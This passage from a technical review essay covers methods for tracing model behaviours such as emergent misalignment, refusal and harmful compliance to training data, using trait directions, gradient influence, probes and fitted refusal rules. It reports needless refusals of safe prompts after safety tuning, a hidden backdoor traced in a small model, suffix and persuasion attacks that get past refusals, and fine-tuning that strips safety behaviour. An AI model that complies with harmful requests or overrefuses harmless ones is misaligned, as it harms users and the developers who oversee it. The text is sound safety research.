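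Gradient methods can be faster than this. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) omit the curvature, compute gradients only for the last four blocks of layers, and store a compressed version of each gradient. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, or roughly 31 GPU-seconds per 1,000 examples. Most of the speedup probably comes from using a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters compared with about 7 billion for the Qwen model.

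Their work also shows that a broad trait can be traced without a direction. They score a training example by how closely its gradient matches the gradients of many unsafe responses. Using many responses partly answers the objection that one output cannot represent a trait. In one test, they scored insecure code and matched secure code against the misaligned answers of a model fine-tuned on the insecure code. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model. For a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. They then removed the 20% of a large public fine-tuning dataset that scored highest against 43,469 unsafe responses. An automated attack that appends a string of characters to a harmful request succeeded 37% of the time on a small Qwen model trained on the rest, compared with 47.7%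 after training on everything. When a language model filtered the data by judging the content of each example, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time, almost no improvement.

Kowal and colleagues tested their methods on OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of dialogues written by people, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest also raised the conversation score to 67, but with an evil score of only 0.8. The method that needs the least compute therefore worked best on the most realistic data, where harmful examples probably look harmful. It is hard to judge how much safety improved, because all three evil scores are near the bottom of the scale. Discarding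 good examples also seems to have little effect on the conversation score, since training on 5% of the data matched training on all of it.

### Two rankings of the same data

The methods rank training examples differently. In Kowal and colleagues' comparison, rankings from the two simpler methods, the vector filter and the projection difference, mostly correlated better with each other and with Concept Influence than with influence functions. Concept Influence and influence functions, which both use gradients, correlated moderately with each other (0.37 to 0.45), except on medical advice.

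Kowal and colleagues conclude that the two families measure "fundamentally different notions of influence". Gradient-based methods estimate how the parameters, and then the predictions, would change if an example counted more. The simpler methods measure how well an example's activations line up with the trait before any fine-tuning, ignoring the effect of removing the example. Concept Influence shares its target with the simpler methods and its use of gradients with the gradient-based ones. Correlations alone can't confirm this interpretation, since two noisy estimates of the same quantity would also differ. The failure on the mathematics data is better support, because the two notions should give different results there.

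The same distinction appears in an experiment by Vetter and colleagues, who ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that control emergent misalignment. This is close to applying a vector filter to pretraining text. The top documents contained recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but it did become misaligned when fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content. So text can closely match a trait in the model's activations without teaching it, and the form of the text, or the style of machine-written prose, also seems to matter.

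The effect of training data also depends on the training procedure. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another group's result for a 32-billion-parameter model, in which low-rank adaptation on insecure code shifted activations towards the misaligned persona but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. A projection score from the original model would be the same in both cases, so it would mispredict the shift in at least one.

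### Tracing a side effect of preference training

The experiments on emergent misalignment use data that researchers designed to be harmful. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) instead studies a problem that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the institute AllenAI. Its developers published the training data and intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders can repeat the last stage of training with changes.

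That stage was direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each training example is a prompt with an accepted and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. AllenAI generated the responses with 20 language models and used GPT-4o to choose the best for each prompt. Before this stage, the model almost always refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them on their own, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 such prompts from real users, the rate of harmful responses was 7.63%.

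Xiao and Aranguri built a direction for this behaviour from 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO but complied with afterwards. For each prompt, they ran both replies through the earlier version of the model and subtracted the activations on the refusal from those on the harmful reply. Their probe is the average of the 150 differences. For each training example, they also computed a vector, the activations on the accepted response minus those on the rejected one, and scored the example by the cosine similarity between that vector and the probe. This is close to the projection difference, but it uses the rejected response in place of the model's own reply, so no new replies have to be generated for the training data.

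They checked the probe by adding it to the activations of the earlier model. Harmful replies rose from 0% to 29% when the prompt included a formatting instruction and barely changed when it did not, so the probe represents this particular failure more than harmfulness in general. They then removed the highest-scoring of the dataset's 378,341 examples, or swapped their accepted and rejected labels, and reran DPO. For comparison, they also ranked the data with a gradient-based method and with a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one.

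| Harmful responses after retraining (7.63% with unedited data) | Probe | Gradient method | Language-model judge | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 examples removed | 5.13% | 3.75% | 3.48% | 6.78% |
| 12,000 examples removed | 3.30% | 3.10% | 3.90% | 8.18% |
| 30,000 examples removed | 2.86% | 5.78% | 3.61% | 6.67% |
| 3,000 labels swapped | 6.38% | 6.71% | 6.89% | 7.68% |
| 12,000 labels swapped | 6.33% | 2.57% | 4.63% | 5.16% |
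| 30,000 labels swapped | 1.66% | 2.51% | 3.73% | 4.96% |

The probe gave the best result for each kind of edit, reducing harmful responses by 63% when 30,000 examples were removed and by 78% when 30,000 labels were swapped. The rival methods did better when only 3,000 examples were removed. With 12,000 swapped labels, the probe did worse than a random choice, while the gradient method cut harmful responses by two thirds. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy further down the ranking, while activation similarity stays meaningful. This explanation fits the removal results but not the swapping results, where the gradient method did as well with 30,000 labels as with 12,000.

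Swapping works partly because it changes what the model learns from an example. Many of the top-ranked examples were harmful requests whose accepted response complied and whose rejected response refused, so the labels look like mistakes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) reports a similar contrast for a model's willingness to say that it cannot answer. Deleting influential fine-tuning examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects across four models, while rewriting their responses had strong effects. But swapping the labels of 30,000 random examples also reduced harmful responses by about a third, so some of the 78% reduction does not depend on choosing the right examples.

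Removing 30,000 examples selected with the probe left scores for mathematics and instruction-following unchanged, but raised needless refusals of safe prompts from 6.8% to 9.2%. Swapping the labels lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised needless refusals to 11.2%. Swapping labels at random did about the same damage, so the damage seems to come from reversing so many preferences at once.

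The researchers also asked which of the 20 language models had caused the problem. They compared how often each model's accepted responses appeared among the 3,000 top-ranked examples, and dropped all the data from the four worst models. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account from the company where Aranguri works, reports a reduction of 84%. That figure comes from a variant that compares each example with all 150 prompts separately and keeps the highest similarity. The averaged probe picked a partly different four models, and dropping them gave a reduction of about 69%. This intervention also removes much more data than the others, since the four models in the best result wrote 92,622 of the accepted responses, about a quarter of the dataset.

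Ranking the whole dataset with the probe took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30, compared with about $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. The $30 does not include building the probe, which required 150 prompts. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 prompts with a language model and sampled 100 replies to each, with and without a formatting instruction, from both versions of the model. Another model then scored the resulting 3.2 million replies for toxicity. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, so its full cost is also higher, but the judge did not need them.

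### Traits nobody thought to look for

Screening with a trait direction can only find data for a trait that someone has already named. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) screens training text with eight trait directions and acknowledges that this method cannot flag a dataset whose harm nobody anticipated.

Kowal and colleagues tried to get around this in a model with only 33 million parameters. They had trained a backdoor into it, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They compared the model's features before and after that training, and used features that appeared only afterwards as attribution targets. Almost all of the ten highest-scoring training examples were ones used to install the backdoor, even though the method had no information about the trigger.

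Xiao and Aranguri's approach works on a full-size model. They compute the similarity between a random sample of user prompts and a random sample of training examples, then cluster the resulting grid of scores. Some clusters matched harmless changes, such as longer greetings and more bold text, and others contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. A person still has to read the clusters to decide which are worrying. The paper credits this technique with revealing the harmful behaviour, but Goodfire is more cautious. The cluster mixed requests that carried a formatting instruction with other harmful requests, and the company does not claim that clustering alone would have identified the trigger.

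## How is training data traced to a fitted decision policy?

A trait direction gives one number for how strongly a concept is present in a model's activations. A decision such as refusing a request may depend on many concepts, some making refusal more likely and others less likely. Habibi and colleagues therefore trace training data to a fitted rule that gives each of 75 features a weight. Their method, Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution, is symbolic because the rule is a formula that a person can read, and mechanistic because the formula's inputs come from inside the network.

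### The argument for using a policy

No circuits are known for behaviours such as sycophancy. Habibi and colleagues argue that knowing the components would not be enough anyway, because it would not show how the model decides. If a model has one feature for violence and another for fiction, a researcher who finds both still can't tell whether the model will write a violent story when asked. The researcher can tell from the weights of a policy, because they measure how much each feature counts.

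They also object that researchers usually apply existing methods after training, which makes it hard to follow a behaviour as the model acquires it. Their own method simulates a training step from the model's current parameters, so a developer could run it at several points during fine-tuning. So far they have applied it only to the model before fine-tuning.

The idea of pairing explicit rules with internal evidence comes from an earlier position paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026). It describes two identical networks trained to turn questions into database queries. One network saw the schema (the description of the database's tables and fields) and the other did not, so it could only memorise. The memorising network still got 94% of field names right on unseen data, and only a check against rules for using a schema exposed the failure. Those rules described how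 a model ought to do the task, whereas the rule in the later paper describes what the model currently does, and the aim is to find which data would change it.

Part of the mechanism behind refusal is already known. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controls refusal. Removing it stopped the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues) identified features that causally affect refusal in two open chat models. A researcher could use either result as an attribution target. The argument about unknown circuits is stronger for sycophancy, on which nobody has yet tried the method. For refusal, the argument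 about decisions is better, because a single direction shows how close a model is to refusing but not which features of the request brought it there.

### Choosing the layer

The method uses features from one layer, so the researchers first had to find a layer that matters for refusal. They computed a refusal direction at each of the model's 28 layers from the activations of 484 harmful and 484 harmless prompts, taken at the marker that closes the user's message. The direction at layer 7 separated the two kinds of prompt best. But a direction can separate prompts without affecting the model's decision, so they also intervened on the most promising layers, using 16 held-out prompts of each kind.

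| Layer | Harmful prompts still refused with the direction suppressed (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused with the direction added (of 16) | Change in the model's other output (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 0.0319 |
| 7 | 9 | 13 | 0.1425 |
| 9 | 0 | 14 | 0.0525 |
| 10 | 0 | 15 | 0.0377 |

Habibi and colleagues chose layer 10. They say it has the lowest KL divergence of the candidates, but layer 5's is lower. The choice still makes sense because layer 5 fails the other two tests, but layer 10's advantage over layer 9 is one prompt and a somewhat smaller side effect.

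The suppression test also does more than remove the direction. Subtracting an activation's component along the direction would remove it, but the researchers multiplied the component by 2.1 before subtracting it, which leaves a slightly larger component pointing the opposite way. The test therefore shows that pushing against the direction stops refusal, but it doesn't establish that refusal needs the direction. Arditi and colleagues tested that more cleanly by subtracting the component without scaling it, at every layer and every token.

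A single direction may also be too simple to capture refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and finds that they differ. The directions for safety refusals resemble each other more than they resemble those for requests that are underspecified or that the model cannot fulfil. Layer 10 could therefore be better for reading some kinds of refusal than others. However, adding any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so one direction may be good enough for choosing a layer.

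### Choosing the features

Habibi and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on 134,218 prompts, half of them harmful. To find the relevant features among its 12,288, they ran the 11,000 evaluation prompts through the model and compared each feature's average activation on harmful and harmless prompts. They kept the 75 features whose averages differed by more than 0.1. Of these, 25 were more active on harmful prompts and 50 on harmless ones. One of the 25 responds to requests for bullying and humiliation, with a difference of 2.52. One of the 50 responds to prompts that ask for a sentence using given words, with a difference of 0.147.

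This criterion selects features that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the policy has to predict which prompts the model refuses, and the model answers more than a third of the harmful ones. If a style of phrasing made the model more likely to answer but was equally common in harmful and harmless prompts, its feature would fail the test, however much it affected refusal.

The number 75 also depends on the autoencoder and the cut-off. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) chooses safety training data using an autoencoder with 131,072 features for a different Llama model. After further training on general text and 51 public safety datasets, the autoencoder yielded 58,729 safety features on one pool of candidate data. The two papers define a relevant feature differently, so the counts are not directly comparable, but 75 inputs is clearly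 a small selection.

### Fitting the rule

For each evaluation prompt, the researchers record the 75 activations and the log-probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't". Arditi and colleagues had similarly used the probability of a typical refusal's first token to avoid generating a full reply to every prompt. About 88% of the model's refusals begin with "I can't", so the method largely misses training data that affects refusals worded in other ways.

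With n prompts, the activations form a matrix X with n rows and 75 columns, and the log-probabilities form a vector Y. The policy is the vector of 75 weights W that best predicts Y from X under ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights:

W = U⁻¹XᵀY, where U = XᵀX + λI

The researchers chose the penalty strength, λ = 5, by cross-validation. The predicted log-probability is the sum of a prompt's activations, each multiplied by its weight. If this sum is above a threshold, the rule counts the prompt as one the model would refuse.

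For the genetic-mutation prompt, the feature for stereotyping protected groups has an activation of 1.94 and a weight of −1.52, so it contributes −2.95. The feature for systemic harm and discrimination contributes −6.03. The 75 contributions sum to about −31, which is below the threshold of −27.95, so the rule correctly predicts that the model will answer. On prompts held out from fitting, the rule is right 64% to 70% of the time.

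The rule has no intercept (constant term), so when none of the 75 features is active, it predicts a log-probability of exactly 0, the maximum, which amounts to certain refusal. Because activations are never negative, the weights have to be mostly negative to bring predictions down to realistic values. In each of the three main fits, eight of the ten largest weights are negative, including several for features that detect harmful content. Habibi and colleagues attribute some of these weights to gaps in the model's safety training, since it often answers harmful requests, and others to features that respond to several unrelated topics. Both explanations may be right, but the missing intercept would produce negative weights even in a model without such gaps.

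The scale of the log-probabilities is also puzzling. The researchers attribute the very low thresholds, between about −26 and −28, to "I can't" being unlikely even for prompts the model refuses. A log-probability of −28 means a probability of less than one in a trillion. Yet in their later curation experiment, the same model gives "I can't" an average probability of 0.631 on harmful prompts. They do not reconcile the two figures. If the log-probabilities used for fitting were wrong, the weights and everything traced to them would be wrong too.

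### How one training step changes the weights

The simulated gradient step on a training pair, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, slightly changes the model's parameters. On the evaluation prompts, this changes the feature activations by ΔX and the probability of refusal by ΔY. The aim is to find ΔW, the resulting change in the policy.

The derivation is short if it starts from the equation that the weights satisfy, UW = XᵀY. After the step, every term has changed a little. Ignoring products of two small changes, the two sides stay equal if

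ΔU W + U ΔW = ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY, where ΔU = ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX

Solving for ΔW and grouping the terms gives two parts:

- Y part: U⁻¹XᵀΔY
- X part: U⁻¹[ΔXᵀ(Y − XW) − XᵀΔX W]

The Y part equals the weights from a ridge regression that predicts the change in refusal from the original activations. If training makes refusal more likely on prompts where a feature is active, that feature's weight rises.

The X part contains two effects. The first depends on Y − XW, the rule's error on each prompt. If a feature becomes more active on prompts where the model is more likely to refuse than the rule predicts, its weight rises. The second effect, from the last term, is a rescaling. If a feature becomes more active on the prompts where it was already active, its weight moves towards zero, because a smaller weight now gives the same prediction.

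A small example with one feature and three prompts shows the size of each part. Suppose that λ = 1 and that one training step has these effects:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation before the step | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Activation after the step | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Refusal log-probability before the step | −4 | −6 | −8 |
| Refusal log-probability after the step | −3.5 | −5.5 | −7.5 |

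Before the step, U = 1² + 2² + 2² + 1 = 10 and XᵀY = −4 − 12 − 16 = −32, so W = −3.2.

For the Y part, each log-probability rises by 0.5, so XᵀΔY = 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 2) = 2.5. Dividing by 10 gives +0.25.

For the X part, the rule's errors are −0.8, 0.4 and −1.6, which add up to −2. Each activation rises by 0.1, so the error term is 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2. The rescaling term is −0.5 × (−3.2) = +1.6. The two terms add up to 1.4, and dividing by 10 gives +0.14.

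The total is ΔW = 0.39, which takes the weight from −3.2 to −2.81. Refitting the rule from scratch gives −2.82, so the approximation works well for a step of this size.

A weight can also rise without the model refusing more. In the example, 0.14 of the 0.39 comes from the feature becoming more active and would appear even if the model's tendency to refuse had not changed.

The researchers measure ΔY directly by running the updated model on the evaluation prompts. To get ΔX, they measure the change in layer 10 activations and multiply it by the autoencoder's encoding weights. This calculation includes only features that were active before the training step, so it misses any that the step switches on.

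The method needs a lot of compute for large datasets because it reruns the whole evaluation set for each training pair. With 200 pairs and 5,000 prompts, that is at least a million model runs. With the 378,341 preference examples that Xiao and Aranguri ranked, it would be about 1.9 billion. Gradient-based influence methods avoid these repeated runs.

### What the score means

A pair's score is the dot product of ΔW and W. It is positive when the pair strengthens the existing policy, which is different from making the model refuse more. In the one-feature example, training made refusal more likely, but the score is 0.39 × (−3.2) ≈ −1.25. When most large weights are negative, a pair that makes refusal more likely in all cases can easily get a negative score.

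The ranking of training pairs depends on the evaluation prompts. Two sets of only harmful prompts, one with 5,326 and the other with 3,986, gave similar rankings (a rank correlation of 0.86), though they share many prompts. Adding harmless prompts lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.72. With sets of only 2,000 prompts, the method could not reliably distinguish refusal pairs from harmless pairs. Refusal pairs scored either slightly higher or much lower on average, depending on which prompts the researchers sampled. The researchers recommend large evaluation sets, which require even more compute.

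### Why harmful and harmless pairs differ

Half of the 200 training pairs combine a harmful prompt with a refusal, and the other half a harmless prompt with a helpful answer. Habibi and colleagues took the refusals from an existing safety dataset and added "I can't provide this." to the start of each one to match the phrase they were measuring.

One feature responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Its weight is −3.14 when the rule is fitted to the larger harmful-only set, and the model refuses these requests less often as the feature becomes more active. All 200 pairs moved the weight towards refusal, but refusal pairs moved it much further. Splitting the change into its parts shows that this was because refusal pairs raised the probability of "I can't" more. Both kinds of pair changed the feature's activations by about the same amount.

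That difference is partly built into the experiment, because only the refusal pairs contain the phrase "I can't", and training a model on replies that begin with it should make it more likely. More surprisingly, helpful answers to harmless prompts also moved the weight towards refusal. The rescaling effect is one possible explanation, because it makes a negative weight less negative whenever the feature becomes more active, whether or not the model refuses more. The researchers report that for some features the influence of harmless pairs is spread more evenly between the two parts, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

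The decomposition is more informative for comparing refusal pairs with each other. The pair that moved this weight furthest towards refusal had the prompt "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English". The researchers see this as a sensible match because questions about language ability are linked to national origin, and they suggest that a larger, targeted dataset could correct the weight. But a teacher or speech therapist could reasonably ask this question, so the pair that most corrects the fitted policy may do so by teaching the model to refuse something it should answer.

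### How one pair shifts unrelated features

The method can also start from one training pair and list the features whose weights that pair changes most. To find unusual effects, the researchers measure how many standard deviations each change is from the average change that all the training pairs cause in the same feature.

When the training pair is a refusal to "Compose a story about murdering a warthog", the most unusual change is in the weight of a feature for violent or sadistic scenes, which moves towards refusal by 0.298, or 2.9 standard deviations above average. The weights for characterising religious groups and for demeaning protected groups also move towards refusal, by about 2 standard deviations each, although the story involves neither. The weight for copyright permission requests moves towards compliance by 0.126. Habibi and colleagues describe these changes as interference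 between features, in which training on one topic alters parameters that the model also uses for others. They consider the ability to measure this interference their most useful practical result.

The paper's own numbers weaken the copyright example. The warthog pair's change for that feature is 1.9 standard deviations above average, which means that a typical training pair moves the weight even further towards compliance. The warthog pair therefore stands out for having less of this effect.

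A similar problem affects another of their examples, a refusal to answer a sexual question. The pair's largest effect is to move a feature for ordinary, harmless questions towards refusal, by 2.374. This change is less than half a standard deviation above average, so many pairs in the set have a similar effect. The researchers suggest that this pair may teach the model to be less informative in general, but it is probably the refusal data as a whole that discourages answering ordinary questions, which agrees with what happened when they trained on it.

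Even without interference inside the network, weights can also move together because multiplying by U⁻¹ divides any change in refusal among features that tend to be active on the same prompts. For example, if training only makes the model refuse violent requests more often, and many of those requests also contain stereotypes, the weight for stereotypes can change too. To establish interference in the network, researchers would need to check whether the model's refusals had changed on prompts about the other topic.

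### Using the scores to choose training data

Habibi and colleagues tested whether their method could improve the 200-pair dataset. They fine-tuned the model on the full dataset and on two reduced versions, and compared the resulting models with the untuned one.

For the first reduced version, they used a threshold to remove pairs automatically. They flagged a harmless pair if it pushed the policy towards refusal more than the median refusal pair did, and a refusal pair if it pushed the policy the other way more than the median harmless pair did. The influence score measures a pair's agreement with the existing weights, but the rule treats it as a measure of how far the pair pushes towards refusal, so the rule may flag the wrong pairs. It flagged 47 of the 100 refusal pairs and 39 of the 100 harmless ones. A median threshold would flag about half of each class if the score carried no information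 about them, so the score seems to have separated them poorly.

For the second version, two of the researchers reviewed 48 refusal pairs whose influence went most strongly in the unexpected direction. They looked at the ten features each pair affected most, five in each direction. A pair counted as misaligned if none of the ten was both relevant to the prompt and moving in the right direction. The reviewers agreed moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement). They removed 34 pairs.

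The main test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Another language model read the first 30 tokens of each reply and classified it as a refusal or an answer. The refusal counts in the table follow from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Model | Training pairs | Judged accuracy | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) | Accuracy from the probability of "I can't" |
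|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0 | 0.850 | 74 | 4 | 0.812 |
| Tuned on all pairs | 200 | 0.795 | 97 | 38 | 0.843 |
| Tuned after threshold removal | 114 | 0.800 | 96 | 36 | 0.842 |
| Tuned after human-reviewed removal | 166 | 0.840 | 96 | 28 | 0.867 |

Fine-tuning on all the pairs made the model refuse almost every harmful prompt, but also more than a third of the harmless ones. Threshold removal raised judged accuracy by only 0.005, or one prompt out of 200. Human-reviewed removal raised it by nine prompts, mostly by reducing needless refusals. None of the tuned models matched the untuned model's judged accuracy, but the human-reviewed version had a higher F1 (0.857 against 0.832). F1 combines precision (the share of refusals that were justified) and recall (the share of harmful prompts refused).

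The last column comes from a larger test on 5,000 prompts, which scores the probability of "I can't" rather than the replies themselves. All three tuned models did better than the untuned one, but the test favours them because they were trained to use this exact phrase and refusals in other words count as failures. The test is fairer for comparing the tuned models with each other, and human-reviewed removal was again the best.

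The result could have a simpler explanation than the influence scores. All 34 pairs that the reviewers removed were refusals, so the share of refusals in the training data fell from 50% to about 40%. A model trained on fewer refusals should refuse fewer harmless prompts, whichever refusals the researchers remove. Threshold removal lowered the share only to about 46%, and its gain was also small. Training on the smaller datasets also took fewer steps, about 31 after human review and 21 after threshold removal, compared with 38 for the full set.

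The researchers did not run a matched control that removed 34 refusals at random, which would have tested this explanation. They acknowledge this, along with their use of only one random seed for training and the overlap between the prompts used to select pairs and the evaluation prompts. They call the evidence preliminary and recommend using the method to decide which pairs people should review, not to filter pairs automatically.

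A list of affected features could help with such a review. Reddy and colleagues use a gradient-based filter to remove examples that weaken safety. The filter scores each example but doesn't list the affected features, so they had to analyse the removed examples separately to find possible causes, such as failed tool calls and direct responses. Nobody has tested whether feature lists lead reviewers to better choices than reading the training pairs alone.

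## Can the same training data affect circuits and decisions differently?

Habibi and colleagues claim that circuits do not show how a model decides. On a strong reading, data can change a decision in a way that no account of circuits would capture. On a weak reading, circuits could account for every decision in principle, but researchers have traced data to only a few circuits. A short derivation using only the influence function and the chain rule, which does not come from the papers discussed here, helps to tell these readings apart.

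### A decision as a weighted sum

Let c₁, …, c_k be the strengths of the model's circuits, each of which depends on the parameters θ. Let d be a number that measures the decision on some set of prompts, such as the average log-probability of a refusal. It has to vary smoothly with the circuits, which is why the yes-or-no outcome itself will not do. If the circuits determine the decision, then d = g(c₁, …, c_k) for some function g, and the chain rule gives

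∇d = w₁∇c₁ + … + w_k∇c_k

Here w_j is the rate at which d changes as c_j grows while the other circuits stay fixed. Substituting ∇d for ∇f in the influence function gives

I(z, d) = w₁ I(z, c₁) + … + w_k I(z, c_k)

To first order, the influence of a training example on a decision is a weighted sum of its influences on the circuits. If the decision depended on only one circuit, with a positive weight, ranking the training examples by their influence on the circuit would give the same order as ranking them by their influence on the decision.

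A training example that strongly affects a circuit will rank high for that circuit but low for the decision if the circuit has little weight in the decision. The rankings can also disagree when an example influences the decision through a circuit the researcher has left out, because the scores for the known circuits do not include that influence.

The remaining source of disagreement is how a method calculates the circuit's score. Chen and colleagues calculate influence using only one head's parameters. In general, this matches the full influence only if the head's strength depends on no other parameters and the curvature matrix does not link the head's parameters to the rest of the network. An induction head fails the first condition because it relies on a previous-token head.

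The equation applies only when a researcher estimates both influences in the same way, so it doesn't cover the two families of rankings that Kowal and colleagues found, which come from different estimators. It also describes influence on the decision itself, not on a policy fitted to it. A fitted policy can misrepresent the decision, so its scores can differ for that reason too.

### A detector and a read-out

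Suppose that the strength of a refusal is y = a × b, where a is the strength of a detector for harmful requests and b is the strength of the read-out, the later part of the network that turns the detector's signal into a refusal. If a = 2 and b = 0.1, then y is only 0.2. The model detects harm well, but this has little effect on its reply.

| Training example | Change in detector a | Change in read-out b | New value of y | Change in y |
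|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the detector | +0.1 | 0 | 2.1 × 0.1 = 0.21 | +0.01 |
| Strengthens the read-out | 0 | +0.1 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.40 | +0.20 |

The weight on the detector is b = 0.1 and the weight on the read-out is a = 2, so the second example contributes 20 times as much to the decision as the first. An attribution target that measures only the detector ranks them in the opposite order, with scores of 0.1 for the first and 0 for the second. A developer who used that target to choose data to make the model refuse more would pick the wrong example.

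Each component's weight is the strength of the other component, so the weights change during training. Once fine-tuning has raised b to 1, the example that adds 0.1 to the detector raises y by 0.1, ten times as much as before. When b is 0, the same example has no influence on y, even though training the read-out could not produce a refusal without a detector. An influence score taken before fine-tuning can therefore be zero for pretraining text that fine-tuning later relies on. Conversely, induction heads in the Pythia models reached similar final scores with or without the most influential text, so text that strongly affects a circuit while it forms may have little effect on the finished model's behavior.

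The weighted sum is also only a first-order approximation. If the model trains on both examples, y rises by 0.22 instead of 0.21 because the stronger detector feeds a stronger read-out. The gap is small here but grows with the size of the changes.

### Detecting harm and refusing

Real models do seem to keep something like a and b separate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two positions in the prompt in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One position is the last token of the user's request, and the other is the last of the template tokens that follow it and close the user's turn. At the end of the request, activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the template, they clustered mainly by whether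 the model would refuse.

The template tokens also affect the decision. When the researchers left them out, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of a set of harmful requests instead of 96%, even though the input contained the whole request in both cases. The other two models also refused less often.

Zhao and colleagues built a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations can make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show whether the directions do different things. The researchers therefore asked after each request whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally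 left it at "No". The harmfulness direction changes what the model represents about the request, while the refusal direction mostly makes it produce words of refusal.

They then fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests outside the training set, but the harmfulness scores of those requests, which measure how close their activations are to the harmful cluster, barely changed. In the terms of the example, this data seems to have lowered b and left a about the same. An attribution target that measured harm detection would probably have given these examples scores near zero, even though they undid the model's refusals.

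The refusal score barely moved either, which complicates the interpretation. A measure of refusal should change when a model stops refusing, so the change may lie downstream of what both scores measure. The scores could also be too coarse to show it, since each averages over every layer and a large change in a few late layers would have little effect on the average.

Refusals can also fail before the read-out, when a model doesn't detect that a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harmfulness score and applied it to harmful requests that each model had accepted. It flagged 93.9% of them for Llama 2, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. By this measure, Llama 3 and Qwen2 failed to detect harm in about 40% to 45% of the requests they accepted. Similarly, the harmfulness score fell below zero under some persuasion attacks, in which an attacker rewrites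 a harmful request to make it sound justified. Training pairs that teach a model to refuse requests it already detects as harmful would probably do little to fix these failures, but data that improves detection might help a lot.

The feature for characterising religious and ethnic groups in Habibi and colleagues' policy fits the pattern in Llama 2. The model refused 36.9% of the prompts on which the feature was moderately active and 26.7% of those on which it was highly active. Training data that made this feature fire more strongly would score well on a target that measures the feature, but it might not produce more refusals. These figures are only correlations, and the feature may respond to a style of question that the model tends to answer for other reasons. Habibi and colleagues split their policy change into X and Y parts to try to separate the two routes for a single training pair.

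### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Before the work on refusal, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed a general version of this picture in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They say that a model has a capability f if a linear function of the activations at some layer gives the output of f. Fine-tuning may then add a small transformation g, which they call a wrapper, so that the model computes g(f(x)).

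In one task, a model that can already count one letter is fine-tuned to count another. In the fine-tuning data, the new letter always appears a fixed number of times more than the old one. If the difference is 3, the model can keep counting the old letter and add 3. This gives the right answer on all the fine-tuning data and the wrong answer on any text where the difference is not 3.

Jain and colleagues found that removing a few weights or neurons after fine-tuning often restored the original capability, and that a little further training brought it back within a few gradient steps. The network could still detect the relevant features, but fine-tuning had changed how it used them. They warn that developers could likewise remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning the model on something that looks unrelated. Most of the evidence comes from very small networks trained on artificial tasks,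 including some whose weights were set directly to implement the capability. Realistic models could behave differently, especially when pretraining has not given them a relevant capability for fine-tuning to wrap.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a full-size model, Llama-7B. Their prompts describe what is in seven boxes, such as an apple in box F and a computer in box Q, and the model has to say what one box contains. In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads do this. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average, the 72 heads matched the full model's accuracy of 66%.

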